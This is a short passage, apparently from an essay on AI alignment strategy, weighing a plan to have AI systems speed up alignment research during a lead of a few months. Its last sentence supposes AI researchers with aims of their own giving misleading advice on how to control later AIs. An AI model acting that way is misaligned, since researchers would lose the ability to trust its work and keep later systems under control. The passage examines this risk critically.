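The backup plan leaves very little time. Alexander gives examples of six-month and two-month leads, while Lifland thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping them. If AIs did research ten times as fast as people, they would produce five years' worth of results during a six-month lead, and people would have those six months to check them. Good tests might catch enough of the mistakes in a forgiving world, where most would be honest ones. But in an adversarial world, the AIs doing the research could have aims of their own, and researchers would be relying on them for advice about how to control later AIs.
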